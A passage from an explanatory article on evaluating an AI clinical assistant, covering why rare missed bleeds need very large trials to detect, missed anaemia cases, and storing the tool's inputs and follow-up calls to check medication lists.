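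Even a complete file would not show whether the software made a difference, because a doctor working alone from the same two-drug list might also have sent him home. The only way to find out is to compare many patients seen with and without the tool. In the earlier invented figures, 30 of every 1,000 patients with a head injury take a blood thinner and don't mention it. If one in 20 of those bled, there would be 1.5 bleeds per 1,000 visits. If the assistant made doctors slightly less likely to ask, so that they missed 33 of these patients instead of 30, there would be one extra bleed in about 6,700 visits. Agweyu and colleagues had 9,347 patients in their main analysis, and simulations after the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000.

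The anaemia results from Kano show that an ordinary clinic can be unaware of the cases it misses. Health workers and physicians both missed most cases, and their records would have agreed. The researchers found the missed cases only because they took blood from people whom nobody had planned to test.

Hospitals could at least store the input that the tool receives. The FDA wants makers to state their tools' data requirements, but that doesn't show whether a particular patient's medication list met them. Penda already stores each input to AI Consult with the output and the final note. It also phones patients eight days after a visit to ask whether they feel better, and about 38% answered during the first study. Asking those patients to read out their medicine labels would add a minute or two to the call and would show how often the list given to the tool was wrong.
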